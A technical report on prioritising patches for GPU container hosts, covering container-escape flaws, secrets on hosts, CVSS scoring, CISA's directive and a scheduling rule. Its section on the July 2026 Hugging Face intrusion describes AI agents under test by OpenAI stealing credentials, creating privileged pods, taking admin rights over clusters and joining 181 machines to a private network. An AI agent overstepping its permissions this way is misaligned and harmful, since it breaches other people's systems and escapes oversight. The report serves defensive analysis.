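Limiting a container's privileges should reduce the damage from CVE-2024-0132, the flaw that mounts the host's file system inside a container, but it doesn't stop the attack. The host's files keep their usual permissions, so an attacker who is root in the container can read nearly all of them and connect to Docker's socket. An ordinary user can read only the files that are open to everyone and normally can't use the socket. This protection works only if the cluster forces containers to run as an ordinary user, because otherwise the attacker can specify root in the image's settings.

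Limits on a container work best against flaws that a program inside it has to exploit. To exploit CVE-2022-0185, the kernel flaw in file-system settings, a program in an ordinary container first had to create a user namespace. Docker's default filter blocks this. Kubernetes leaves the filter off unless the pod or the node's configuration turns it on, and the Restricted level requires it.

| Weakness | What removing rights from the container achieves |
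|---|---|
| NVIDIAScape (toolkit hook) | Nothing, because the hook runs first and on the host |
| CVE-2026-41567 (Docker's copy command) | Nothing, because Docker itself runs the attacker's program as root |
| CVE-2024-0132 (host files mounted in the container) | The files still appear, but an ordinary user can do less with them |
| CVE-2022-0185 (kernel) | Blocks the attack, if the filter is on and the container lacks the capability |
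| CVE-2026-24187 (GPU driver) | Probably little, because any GPU container must be able to send the driver commands |
| Network capabilities at Replicate | Stops the attack |
| A mounted Docker socket | Refusing the mount closes this route |

User namespaces would help against more of these flaws than any other limit, but NVIDIA's GPU Operator does not support them for containers that request GPUs. Anyone running GPU hosts should therefore not postpone a toolkit fix just because the containers have few privileges. Limited privileges may be a good reason to postpone a kernel fix, provided someone has checked that the attack needs a privilege the containers lack.

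### Flaws that depend on a setting

Whether a host is vulnerable can also depend on the toolkit's configuration. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0136* (2025) describes a flaw that could let a hostile image read and write the host's devices, but only if the toolkit is configured in a non-default way. Linux presents hardware such as disks as device files, and a program that can write to a disk's device file can alter anything on the disk, whatever the permissions on individual files.

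CVE-2024-0137 has the same condition. According to the vulnerability database Mondoo, code from a hostile image could run in the host's network namespace, where it would use the host's network connections like an ordinary program on the host. It could then contact services that accept connections only from the machine itself. It might also reach the cloud's metadata service, which provides the machine's cloud credentials, because the usual ways of blocking containers from that service often don't apply to programs on the host's network.

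Both flaws give an image something that the Baseline level refuses when a pod requests it. Baseline can't stop this because the image never makes the request.

Mondoo lists a severity score of 5.5 out of 10 for CVE-2024-0137, which is modest for a flaw that might expose a machine's cloud identity. CVE-2024-0136 scores higher, with 7.6 from NVIDIA and 8.4 from the US standards agency NIST. Their ratings differ only in how hard the attack is to carry out, which NVIDIA rates as hard and NIST as easy.

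NVIDIA also lists different vulnerable toolkit versions than NIST does, giving versions up to 1.17.0 where NIST gives everything before 1.17.3. A cautious operator would use NIST's range, but the difference hardly matters now because fixing the July 2026 toolkit flaw requires version 1.19.1.

NVIDIA's descriptions don't identify the setting responsible. An operator who has never changed the toolkit's configuration can put these two flaws near the end of the queue. On an old cluster, where someone may have changed the configuration years ago, upgrading is probably quicker than investigating.

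### What a host may hold

Attackers who control a host can read nearly every file on it and the memory of every container it runs. The secrets they find vary greatly in how much they give access to and how long they keep working.

| Secret | What it opens | How long it normally lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys in environment variables | Whatever the program uses, such as a database, a queue or a paid AI service | Until someone replaces them |
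| Kubernetes service-account token | Whatever the cluster allows that account to do, from almost nothing to everything | Current tokens expire and stop working when their pod is deleted; older ones can last indefinitely |
| The machine's cloud identity | Storage, registries and other cloud services that the machine may use | Usually hours, but code on the machine can keep fetching new credentials |
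| Registry key | Private images and, if the key allows uploads, the power to replace them | From hours to indefinitely |
| Login key shared by many machines | Root on every machine that accepts it | Until someone removes it from all of them |
| Key for signing login tokens | Any account whose tokens the service checks with that key | Until the service stops trusting it |
| A customer's own cloud keys | The customer's systems outside the service | Often until the customer replaces them |

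Secrets in environment variables are the easiest to steal, because Linux lets a program read its own environment variables from a file. An attacker who can make the program read that file may get them without escaping the container or even running code.

A stolen service-account token can be dangerous even though it is short-lived. Kubernetes gives each pod a service account, and the account's role lists which requests the pod may make to the cluster. Software that runs on every node, such as a storage driver, puts its token on every node. If that software's account has broad rights over the cluster, an attacker who takes over even the least important node gets those rights. An operator can check for this by listing the accounts on each kind of node and reviewing their roles, which takes far less time than upgrading the nodes.

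Shared login keys have a similar effect outside Kubernetes. In 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested a cluster whose provider confirmed that its infrastructure key gave root access to every host without a password. They do not report where the provider kept the key. If a copy was on any machine that customers' code could reach, a single escape on that machine would have exposed the whole cluster.

An attacker who steals a registry key that can upload images can replace one that other hosts already trust, and those hosts will download and run the replacement. Most hosts only download images, so an operator can usually give them a read-only key without affecting any job.

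### SAP AI Core in 2024

Companies use SAP AI Core to develop, train and run AI models, often giving it access to their other cloud systems. In *SAPwned*, Wiz describes how its researchers took over the service. They started an ordinary training job, as any customer might, used it to run their own code, and then moved through SAP's internal systems.

Wiz researchers could read and modify container images and became administrators of SAP's Kubernetes cluster, according to Security Affairs' *SAPwned flaws in SAP AI core could expose customers’ data*. They also reached customers' private files and their credentials for Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's Azure and SAP's own cloud database. According to SecurityWeek, Wiz reported five flaws in January and February 2024, and SAP had patched them all by 15 May.

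The customers' credentials make this case more serious than a takeover of one service. A company might give SAP AI Core a key so that a training job can read its data in Amazon's cloud. A thief can use that key directly against the company's Amazon account, and SAP would see nothing unusual. The damage depends on the rights each customer gave its key, which SAP may not know.

Wiz argues that AI services are especially prone to isolation failures, because running a customer's model amounts to running arbitrary code. Wiz sells cloud security and chose which services to test, so its research can't show how common such failures are. But the SAP findings resemble its results at Replicate and Hugging Face, where its researchers also used permission to run a model to gain access that no customer should have.

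### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intruders who entered Hugging Face through an uploaded dataset in July 2026 used the same kinds of secret. They were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and they were active from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a much fuller one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the fuller report at length. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, most of which had failed.

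#### From a dataset to a worker's secrets

Hugging Face first said that both weaknesses in its dataset software had let the intruders run code. The later report instead describes one of them as a way to read files.

The intruders used HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers in which a file can refer to another file for some of its data. They submitted a dataset that referred to a file on the worker, and the loader opened that file and returned its contents as if they were part of the dataset. According to Nanos and colleagues, the file was the one in which Linux lists a running program's environment variables. This gave the intruders the worker's secrets and tokens, although none of their code had run. They obtained the worker's source code in the same way.

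They used what they had learned to exploit the other weakness, in the configuration templates, and ran commands inside a pod on Hugging Face's production cluster.

#### From a worker to several clusters

The rest of the attack relied mainly on valid credentials and excessive permissions. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* and Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* describe the main steps:

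1. The intruders used the cloud's metadata service, which the worker could reach. This presumably gave them the machine's identity.
2. They asked Kubernetes for tokens belonging to the cluster's storage driver and received some that were valid for 24 hours.
3. They checked what the driver's account could do and found that it could create pods anywhere in the cluster. They immediately created a privileged pod with the host's file system mounted, which gave them root on the node. They then spread to eleven nodes with pods that restarted themselves, so deleting the pods alone would not have removed the intruders.
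4. They read the secrets stored in the cluster, including a single object that held 136 keys. One key belonged to an internal connector that several clusters shared, and it carried full administrator rights. The intruders became administrators of two clusters within one second.
5. They also took a key for signing login tokens and gained access to the company's source code system.

Another of the 136 keys, a reusable one belonging to Hugging Face's automated testing system, let new machines join the company's private network. Tailscale, which makes the network's software, says the intruders used the key to add 181 machines. Nobody found a flaw in Tailscale's software.

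Nanos and colleagues report that the intruders became cluster administrators on 11 July, about 13 hours after they first ran code on the workers. Hugging Face detected and contained them on Monday, 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a warning went unanswered over the weekend.

#### What would have stopped them

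skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's own list of weaknesses: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. An up-to-date toolkit, runC or GPU driver would have made no difference to the steps above. An operator that ranks its hosts only by missing patches would have given these workers a low place in the queue.

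Hugging Face already knew about one of the weaknesses, because Wiz had also taken on a node's identity there in 2024. Either the company's fix did not cover the dataset workers or a later change undid it, so operators should retest this kind of fix whenever they add a new kind of worker.

Nanos and colleagues point out that the cluster had no policy to reject privileged pods or pods that mount host folders. The Baseline policy would have rejected the pod in step 3 if it had applied to every namespace where the driver's account could create pods, including the namespace for system software, which is often exempt. Removing the account's right to create pods would have been more reliable, since a storage driver rarely needs it.

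Shorter-lived tokens would probably not have protected the first cluster, because the intruders used the driver's token at once. A short lifetime only limits how long a stolen token keeps working. Narrower permissions would have helped from the start. If the connector had used a different key for each cluster, reading the secrets of one cluster would not have given the intruders administrator access to another.

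The damage to customers was small. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face as finding that the intruders had opened five datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass. The only customer records they read concerned search queries sent to the dataset server. Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. The intruders' narrow aim probably explains much of the limited damage. An attacker with the same access who wanted customers' private models would have had at least two days to look for them.

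Hugging Face closed both weaknesses in its dataset software and rebuilt the compromised nodes. Forkast adds that the company blocked pods from the metadata service, rebuilt the affected cluster and replaced all its credentials. According to Forkast, it also gave the connector separate credentials for each cluster. Hugging Face tightened its rules on which pods a cluster accepts and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

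### Replacing secrets after exposure

After an operator upgrades the toolkit, a hostile image can no longer use the old flaw, but a key that an attacker copied earlier still works, often from anywhere on the internet. Fixing an exposed host therefore includes replacing the secrets it could reach.

Copied credentials can remain after intruders are removed, as happened in the July intrusion. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had removed the intruders, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials while investigating its own systems and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already invalidated them, according to Nanos and colleagues. If it had only repaired the dataset software, those credentials might still have worked.

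If an operator puts new keys on a host that an intruder still controls, the intruder can read those too. The safest order is to revoke the most powerful keys immediately, patch or rebuild the hosts, and only then issue replacements. Revoking a key before its replacement is ready will interrupt some services. The interruption is usually worth accepting for a key with administrator rights over a cluster, but perhaps not for one that grants read access to a public dataset.

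Revoking a key may also leave behind whatever the thief did with it:

- Machines that joined a private network with a stolen key can stay connected after the key is revoked, so the operator has to find and remove them.
- A thief with a signing key can create valid login tokens. The service has to stop trusting the old key, which may log out every user.
- A thief with an upload key may have changed images in the registry. The operator has to compare their digests with a trusted record or build the images again.
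- A cluster administrator can create new accounts and hide new pods among thousands of others. Rebuilding the cluster, as Hugging Face did, may be quicker than searching for them all.

An operator seldom knows for certain whether anyone has exploited a flaw, and replacing every secret after every announcement would be exhausting. A reasonable way to decide when to replace them is to consider who chose the code that ran on the host. Suppose a public GPU service ran customers' images on shared hosts with a vulnerable toolkit for months after Wiz explained NVIDIAScape in July 2025. Anyone with an account could have attacked those hosts, so the operator should assume that the secrets on them have leaked. A training machine that ran only the company's own signed images over the same period probably needs just the patch, unless its logs show something odd.

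Operators can replace secrets much more easily if they know where the secrets are stored. Tailscale describes two ways to expose fewer long-lived keys. The first is a secret store that holds the permanent key and issues only temporary ones, although Tailscale says this takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. The second is a proxy, a separate program that receives the worker's requests, adds the key and forwards them, so the worker never holds the key.

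Tailscale sells such a proxy and says it would have prevented the theft of the 136 keys. That is plausible, but an intruder on the worker could still send requests through the proxy during the intrusion. Once the intrusion ended, the operator would have no stolen copies of the keys to worry about.

Neither method helps much with customers' keys. The operator can delete its copies, but only the customer can revoke a key to the customer's cloud account. The customer has no reason to revoke it until the operator tells them that the host was exposed.

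## What do severity scores and official deadlines say to fix first?

Severity scores and official deadlines give different priorities to NVIDIAScape, a flaw that lets a malicious container image run code as root on its host. NVIDIA rates it critical, at 9.0 out of 10. But under the US government's current deadlines, a federal agency could leave it unpatched on a host with no public address until the next major upgrade. Neither the score nor the deadline depends on whether strangers can run images on that host.

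### Too many flaws to fix at once

More than 100,000 new vulnerabilities were publicly recorded between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, or roughly 1,400. An operator who could identify those in advance could postpone patching nearly all the others.

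Organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes two US officials on Verizon's 2026 breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

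Although vulnerabilities are increasing in general, Nanos and colleagues found no clear rise in most core GPU software. Operators of GPU hosts still have to deal with the growing number of vulnerabilities elsewhere, because those hosts also run Linux, Docker and much else, and the same few engineers usually patch all of it.

### How NVIDIAScape gets 9.0

CVSS version 3.1 scores a flaw from 0 to 10 using the answers to eight questions, and each possible answer has a fixed value. The set of answers is called a vector. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists NVIDIA's vector for NVIDIAScape.

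| Question | NVIDIA's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | On an adjacent network | 0.62 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | Low, such as an ordinary account | 0.68 |
| Must another person do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes ("scope changed") | Selects the formula |
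| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | High | 0.56 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148.
2. Convert the result into an impact score: 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048.
3. Multiply the first four values to get an exploitability score: 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.268.
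4. Add the two scores and multiply by 1.08, because the scope changed. This gives 8.98, which CVSS rounds up to 9.0.

The score of 9.0, the lowest that counts as critical, depends on NVIDIA's debatable choice of "adjacent network" as the attack vector. That normally means the attacker has to be on the same local network as the target, but a hostile image comes from a registry, so the attacker can be anywhere. If NVIDIA had chosen "local", on the grounds that the attack happens on the host itself, the score would be 8.8 and the flaw would be rated "high". With "network", the score would be 9.9.

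### What an operator can adjust

CVSS has optional environmental metrics for adapting a score to a particular system. An operator can change any of the eight answers and mark confidentiality, integrity and availability as more or less important than usual. The table applies these metrics to three of the deployment types described earlier. Another operator might reasonably choose different answers.

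| Host | Changed answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPU service, several customers on a host (type A) | Attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 10.0 |
| Public GPU service, a VM for each customer (type B) | The same, but the damage stays inside the customer's own VM | 8.8 |
| Training machine that runs only signed images (type F) | High complexity, and the attacker needs high privileges | 7.7 |

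The order is sensible, but all three scores are at least 7.7, so a company whose policy is to fix everything above 7 within a month would give all three hosts the same deadline.

The environmental metrics can lower a score much more than they can raise it. If a test machine holds nothing of value, an operator can mark all three kinds of damage as unimportant, which lowers NVIDIA's score for NVIDIAScape from 9.0 to 7.4. Marking all three as highly important raises it only to 9.1, because CVSS caps the combined damage at 0.915 and NVIDIAScape is already at 0.9148. The 0.1 increase comes from a small difference between the base and environmental formulas.

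CVSS therefore doesn't capture most of what makes one shared host more dangerous than another. A host with two customers and a host with eighty both score 10.0. A node that holds an administrator's key to the whole cluster scores the same as one that holds no keys, as long as an attacker could take over both.

Some new flaws also lack a score. Since April 2026, NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, has analysed only the CVEs it considers priorities, and the rest arrive with no CVSS score, according to Endor Labs' *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement*. NVIDIA scores the flaws in its own products, so missing scores are more likely to affect the open-source libraries inside an operator's images.

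### Will anyone exploit it?

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, publishes new estimates every day. A statistical model calculates them from information such as the type of flaw, the product and whether working attack code is public.

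EPSS scores help when choosing among thousands of flaws. They can't help an operator decide which hosts to patch first for the same flaw, because each flaw has a single score. A toolkit flaw with a score of 2% would have that score on both a GPU cloud that accepts anyone's images and a locked-down training cluster, although nearly all the attacks would presumably happen on services like the GPU cloud.

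EPSS may also underestimate how likely attackers are to exploit flaws through container images. It is trained on recorded attacks, many of them detected by network sensors and decoy servers. When a customer uploads a hostile image to a GPU service, the attack doesn't reach any of those, and a provider that catches it may never report it.

KEV is a catalogue that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in 2021. CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers have used it. A listing is strong evidence of danger, but it may come very late.

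CVE-2022-0492, for example, is a container escape in the Linux kernel. An older version of control groups, the feature that limits a container's resources, lets an administrator choose a program that the kernel runs as root on the host when the last process in a group exits. Linux did not properly check who was choosing the program, so code in some containers could choose its own. Docker's default restrictions block the attack, but not every container has them. The flaw became public in early 2022, and CISA listed it in 2026.

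Other listings have taken even longer. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes six additions from August 2026, including CVE-2015-3246, a 2015 flaw that helps only an attacker who is already on the machine.

Attackers may return to an old flaw when they find a new use for it, so a late listing doesn't prove that CISA missed years of attacks. But an operator who waits for a listing is relying on somebody else to be attacked first, notice the attack and report it.

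### The US directive

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers a few questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers determines the action. Carnegie Mellon University developed the method, and its vulnerability centre, CERT/CC, publishes the trees.

On 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, made one of these trees compulsory for federal civilian agencies. It replaced two earlier directives, one that used CVSS to set deadlines for internet-facing systems and another that put every KEV flaw on a fixed timetable.

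The new tree has four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

- **Is the machine publicly exposed?** It is if "unauthenticated or untrusted entities" can access it over a public network such as the internet.
- **Is the flaw in KEV?**
- **Is the attack automatable?** It is if attackers can reliably automate the first four stages: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw.
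- **Does the attacker get total control?** This means full control of the vulnerable software, or access to all the information on the system. Anything less is partial.

Each agency answers the first question for each of its machines, and CISA publishes answers to the others. CISA says it publishes them for every CVE, but VulnCheck found that only 45.8% had them, so agencies would have to work out the missing answers themselves.

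The directive has 16 combinations. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, and "check" means the agency must also examine the machine for signs of a break-in.

| Publicly exposed? | In KEV? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Partial | Next upgrade |
| No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
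| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 60 days |
| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
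| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check |

The deadlines are in calendar days, including weekends. *Responding to CISA Binding Operational Directive 26-04* (chrisnaish, 2026) says the clock starts when CISA lists the flaw in KEV or when the agency's monitoring system finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. The deadline moves if an answer changes. Agencies must meet the deadlines starting 7 December 2026.

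#### NVIDIAScape's deadline

CISA published its answers for NVIDIAScape on 18 July 2025: no known exploitation, not automatable, total control. On a host that is not publicly exposed, those answers give a deadline of "next upgrade". A flaw that gave an attacker only partial control would get the same deadline.

If CISA added NVIDIAScape to KEV, the deadline for the same host would become 14 days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) implies a three-day deadline, because it says that any KEV flaw with total control gets three days and a check. CERT/CC's table, which DePinto and Wang reproduce in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, contradicts this. Anyone who builds the rules into a patching tool should work from the table.

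The next table gives NVIDIAScape's deadline for each set of answers. Total control applies throughout.

| Answers about the flaw | Host not publicly exposed | Host publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's published answers | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| The same, but in KEV | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| The same, but automatable | 60 days | 3 days |
| In KEV and automatable | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

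CISA's three answers are out of date. They still carried their July 2025 date after CISA updated its part of the CVE record in February 2026. CISA answered "none" for exploitation, which in SSVC means that there are no known attacks and no public example of how to carry one out. But Wiz had explained the attack, including its three-line build file, the day before CISA gave that answer. The record now links to Wiz's explanation and to a two-part blog post about the escape. This mistake doesn't affect the deadline, which under the directive depends only on whether a flaw is in KEV.

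CISA's answer of "not automatable" has a much larger effect, and it is doubtful for a public GPU service. A script could open an account, upload the image and start it on one host after another. Checks on new customers' identity or payment details might stop the script, so the right answer could vary by provider. CISA's answer is more reasonable for a company's internal cluster, where the attacker has to trick an employee into downloading the image.

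### Is public exposure the right question?

Public exposure is only one of the four questions that determine the deadline, but changing that answer alone changes the deadline in six of the eight possible cases. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that taking a machine off the public internet can move 76.7% of its CVEs to a longer deadline, and recommends doing so.

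That is good advice for flaws exploited by sending requests to a machine, since an attacker who can't reach the machine can't exploit them. Removing a host's public address extends the deadline for patching NVIDIAScape from 14 days to the next upgrade, but it doesn't make the host any safer from this flaw, because the host can still download and start a malicious image. Wiz calls internet exposure irrelevant when deciding where to patch NVIDIAScape first.

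CISA's definition of public exposure is broader than this objection assumes. A GPU cloud customer is an untrusted entity who uses a public network to start a program on the host. The definition applies regardless of the machine's "physical or logical location", so a private address doesn't exclude a host. A cautious operator could therefore count every host that runs customers' images as publicly exposed. The deadline for patching NVIDIAScape would then be 14 days, or three if the attack is also automatable.

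Few operators are likely to read it that way, because the directive refers them to narrower guidance. CISA's *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance* recommends finding exposed machines with services such as Shodan and Censys, which scan the internet for machines that respond. A GPU host that only takes jobs from the provider's own control software would not respond to those scans. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* adds that agencies must label every machine that outsiders can reach at a routable IP address, which also leaves out such a host.

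The directive provides some protection against assuming too readily that a machine isn't exposed. One scan that finds a machine exposed is enough to count it as exposed, and Automox, which sells patching software, reports that agencies must also treat a machine as exposed if they don't know. But an operator whose scans find nothing will probably believe they know the machine isn't exposed.

Even the broad reading does not cover an internal cluster whose researchers download public images. An employee fetches the image over an outgoing connection, so the stranger who published it never accesses the host.

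#### A better question from FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the US government program that certifies cloud services for federal use, has a definition that fits images much better. Its vulnerability rules cover "internet-reachable" flaws, which FedRAMP (2026) defines as those that a payload from the public internet might trigger. The definition explicitly includes flaws on machines with no direct route to or from the internet.

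FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker types a hostile command into a public web form, and the web server passes it to a database on a private network, which executes it. The other example is Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that attackers could often trigger on machines far behind the public servers.

FedRAMP doesn't mention container images, but an image is clearly a payload. Images that customers upload to a GPU cloud come from the internet, as do images that employees download from Docker Hub. A training machine that accepts only images built and signed inside the company receives no images from the internet, unless an attacker has taken over the build system. FedRAMP's question therefore separates these hosts much as Wiz's advice does.

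Two more of the rules would make NVIDIAScape more urgent on a public GPU service:

- Providers must assume that an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. With "reachable" in place of "exposed", CISA's table would then give three days.
- Providers must rate the possible harm from N1 to N5, partly by how many agencies it would affect. A disruptive effect on one agency is N3, but the same effect on two or more is N4. N5 is for a flaw that could be debilitating for more than one.

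Ratings under the second rule depend on how many tenants a flaw affects, which neither CVSS nor CISA's table can take into account. Suppose two agencies have containers on the same vulnerable host. An escape could expose large amounts of data from both, which would rate at least N4. Providers in the two highest certification classes should treat a reachable, exploitable flaw at that level as a reportable incident until they have reduced the danger, even if nobody has attacked them. If each agency had its own VM, the escape would expose only one of them and the rating could drop to N3.

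FedRAMP also lets a provider gain time by blocking the payload before it reaches the vulnerable software. A GPU service could try this with NVIDIAScape by rejecting any image that sets LD_PRELOAD, the environment variable the attack uses. It would probably also have to check the variables that customers add when they start a container. This would block some legitimate images, so upgrading the toolkit may well be less trouble.

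Providers need to follow these rules from 7 December 2026 to get or keep a certification. FedRAMP (2026) introduced the rules in 2025 and, because of the directive, made them compulsory about six months earlier than planned. Providers with a plan to catch up have until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that still doesn't comply. The ratings count only federal agencies, so a provider would have to extend them to its other customers itself.

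### Who the directive was written for

CISA's directive puts public exposure first, which is sensible for most federal agencies' machines. Staff choose the software on those machines, and an outsider's best chance of getting in is a flaw in something that faces the internet. Few agencies rent GPUs to strangers, so it would be unfair to judge the directive as if CISA had written it for GPU clouds.

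CISA also has evidence for putting exposed machines first. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports CISA's view that intruders already inside a network mostly use legitimate tools and administrators' credentials, and seldom need a flaw in a product. The July intrusion at Hugging Face fits this view, because the AI agents spread mainly with valid credentials.

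The directive also lets agencies postpone some work. When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop. If engineers don't have to hurry with that 60%, they can fix the 1% much faster. The deadlines are upper limits, though, and agencies must still fix every flaw as quickly as they can, including those due at the next upgrade.

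Three days may still be too short. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline. Upgrading GPU drivers one node at a time on the 400-node cluster described earlier would take nearly all three days, not counting time to test the new driver. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

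The second gap matters for container escapes. CISA took four years to list CVE-2022-0492. If the directive had been in force in 2022, the fix for a flaw with the same answers as NVIDIAScape could have waited for the next upgrade throughout that time.

The table also treats each flaw separately, although attackers often combine them. In an example from Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, an agency could defer fixing flaws in an exposed web server and an internal Windows system, even though an attacker could use the two together to take over the whole network. Securin sells its own ranking of vulnerabilities, but the problem is real. An attacker could likewise combine a model-server flaw with a GPU driver flaw, yet the deadline for the driver flaw alone might be months away.

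The directive is aimed at federal agencies, but it can also affect GPU providers. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) explains that the directive covers cloud services that agencies use, whether or not FedRAMP has certified them, and that the agency is responsible for meeting the deadlines. An agency that trains models on a rented cluster would have to make its provider patch in time. Automox expects auditors and insurers to apply the same deadlines to private companies, as they did with KEV. Automox would benefit if they did, but KEV is a reasonable precedent for its prediction.

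A provider that copies the table unchanged could defer patching NVIDIAScape on the hosts where a stranger can exploit it most easily. The simplest correction is to replace the first question with one closer to FedRAMP's: can an outsider supply the input that the vulnerable software processes? For the toolkit, that input is container images. If CISA's answers to the other questions stay the same, NVIDIAScape would then have a 14-day deadline on public GPU services, on runners that build outsiders' images and on internal clusters that use public images. It could still wait for the next upgrade on a training machine that runs only signed images.

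Fourteen days is a more sensible deadline for those hosts, but it applies equally to a host with eighty customers, a VM with one, and a research cluster where an attacker would first have to fool an employee. The operator still has to decide which to patch first.

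## In what order should an operator fix a mixed fleet?

An operator should start with the hosts where each hour of work removes the most risk. On most mixed fleets, those are the machines that run outsiders' images in ordinary containers, including those with no public address. Deadlines such as CISA's limit how long the work may take, but a team that can only do one job at a time must also decide what to fix first.

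The method below estimates the risk to each group of hosts and then sorts the jobs. The example fleet is imaginary, and its numbers are guesses that show how the method works. A real operator would need to replace all of them.

### Risk per month

For each group of hosts, the operator multiplies three numbers:

r = p × q × b

- p is the chance that someone runs a hostile image on the group within a month.
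- q is the chance that the attack then gets past the remaining barriers, such as a VM.
- b is the loss if it does. The unit is arbitrary, and here 100 points stands for exposing the customers of a public GPU service.

The result, r, is the expected loss per month while the group stays unpatched. The value of p depends mostly on who picks the image. Isolation and privileges affect q, and the number of tenants and the secrets within reach affect b.

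The operator also needs h, the hours the fix takes. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* recommends treating each pairing of a fix with an installed version as one unit of work. That suits this method because one upgrade often removes several flaws. Moving a host to toolkit 1.19.1 fixes all four toolkit flaws described earlier, so the operator should weigh their combined risk against a single set of hours.

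The table gives one group to each of the six deployment types.

| Group | p | q | b | r | h | r/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Public GPU service, shared hosts | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| B. Public GPU service, a VM for each customer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| C. Internal cluster running public images | 0.02 | 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.08 |
| D. Build and evaluation runners | 0.1 | 1 | 80 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
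| E. Public model endpoint | 0.001 | 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.00625 |
| F. Training machines running signed images | 0.002 | 1 | 60 | 0.12 | 30 | 0.004 |

Groups A and B differ only in q, because the VM is assumed to stop nine attacks out of ten. Group D needs just four hours because its jobs are short and the operator can replace idle runners quickly. Group E is the only one the public can contact directly, but a hostile image is very unlikely to reach it.

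### Smith's rule

While the team fixes one group, the others stay exposed. Each group's total exposure is its risk, r, multiplied by the hours until its fix is finished. The operator wants to minimize the sum of these exposures.

Doing the jobs in descending order of r/h, the risk removed per hour of work, gives the lowest sum. Wayne Smith published this rule in his 1956 scheduling paper, *Various optimizers for single‐stage production*. The proof only requires comparing two neighbouring jobs.

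Suppose the team starts job i at time t and does job j immediately afterwards. Together they add

rᵢ(t + hᵢ) + rⱼ(t + hᵢ + hⱼ).

If the team swaps them, they add

rⱼ(t + hⱼ) + rᵢ(t + hᵢ + hⱼ).

Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves rⱼhᵢ − rᵢhⱼ. The swap helps when this difference is positive, which is exactly when rⱼ/hⱼ is greater than rᵢ/hᵢ. The swap doesn't affect any other job, because the pair takes the same total time in either order.

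If a sequence isn't in descending order of ratio, at least one neighbouring pair has the lower ratio first. Swapping that pair reduces the total, so the original sequence wasn't the best. Jobs with equal ratios can go in either order without changing the total.

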